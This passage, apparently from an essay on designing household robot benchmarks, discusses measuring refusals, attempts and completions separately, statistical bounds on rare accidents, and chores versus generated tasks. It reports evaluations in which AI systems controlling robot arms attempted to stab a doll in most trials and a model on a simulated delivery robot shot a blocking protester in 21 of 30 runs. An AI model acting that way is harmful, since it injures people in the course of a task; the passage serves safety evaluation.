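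A broader benchmark also needs to measure harmful attempts separately from completions, because a system may fail to cause harm through lack of ability rather than refusal. In September 2026, the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, which gave three systems controlling real robot arms dangerous instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll, in 100 trials each. According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese technology report, GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful act in 97% of trials and succeeded in about 60%. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted it in 80% and succeeded in 34%. MolmoAct2, a specialised robot policy, never refused but succeeded in only 6%.

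A benchmark that counted only completed harm would rank MolmoAct2 as the safest of the three models, when it was probably just the worst at completing tasks. Recording refusals, attempts and completions separately avoids this mistake. A refusal rate can also mislead when most refusals come from a single task. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that 20 of the 22 refusals came from one model refusing one task. Fable's 20% refusal rate therefore reflects a firm limit on one kind of harm, with little sign of general caution.

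Household robots will more often cause harm that nobody asked for. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models on a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while three other models never shot anyone. Even with no shootings in 30 runs, a model's true rate could still be as high as 11%, the upper limit of the Wilson interval. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 380 runs without an incident. Measuring harm is therefore one of the more demanding requirements, at least when the accidents are rare.

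Ordinary tasks can supply some of this data with little extra work. The simulator already computes every contact, so it could record hard collisions, broken dishes and spills in every episode, whether or not the robot finishes the task.

### Do users need puzzles solved?

One serious objection, on current evidence, is that someone who buys a household robot wants the dishes put away every day and has little use for a leaning tower. The models in Artificial Analysis's test could often work an abacus but hardly ever load a dishwasher. Researchers who responded to that result by working on counterweights would have the wrong priorities.

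A broader benchmark should score chores and puzzles separately. It should also run more episodes of simple chores than of puzzles, since a robot with no failures in 100 episodes could still have a true failure rate of almost 4%. For a daily chore, that would mean a failure about once a month.

However, simple chores can become complicated. A plate may have to go behind one that is already in the rack, or a cup may stand in front of the only free space on a shelf. These are small versions of the chain and the loop, and a robot trained only with empty racks may not detect them. It is not yet known whether success on block tasks predicts success in such situations, but researchers could find out by running the same systems on both. If the scores were unrelated, there would be little reason to include block tasks in household benchmarks.

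### Varied but irrelevant tasks

Task generators don't select tasks for their usefulness to people. CompoSuite is as likely to generate the task of putting a dumbbell in a bin behind a wall as that of putting a plate on a shelf. A policy could improve on thousands of such combinations without becoming more useful, and the large number of tasks would make the improvement look more impressive than it is. METR expects benchmark tasks in general to be easier than real work, because tasks that take little effort to run and score are also easy to train on. Generated tasks take about as little effort as any.

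One requirement is to base the constraints on real life. Designers could watch recordings of people tidying kitchens and count how often one object blocks another, how often something has to be set aside on the counter, and how often a mistake can't be reversed. The generator could then produce these situations about as often as they occur, along with fewer cases that are rarer and harder.

The benchmark should also keep a fixed set of chores that people chose, like those in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, and rank the same systems on both these chores and the generated tasks. If the rankings largely agree, the generated tasks are a convenient substitute during development. If they disagree, the generated tasks may still help researchers find out why a robot fails, but a high score on them would be weak evidence that the robot is worth buying.
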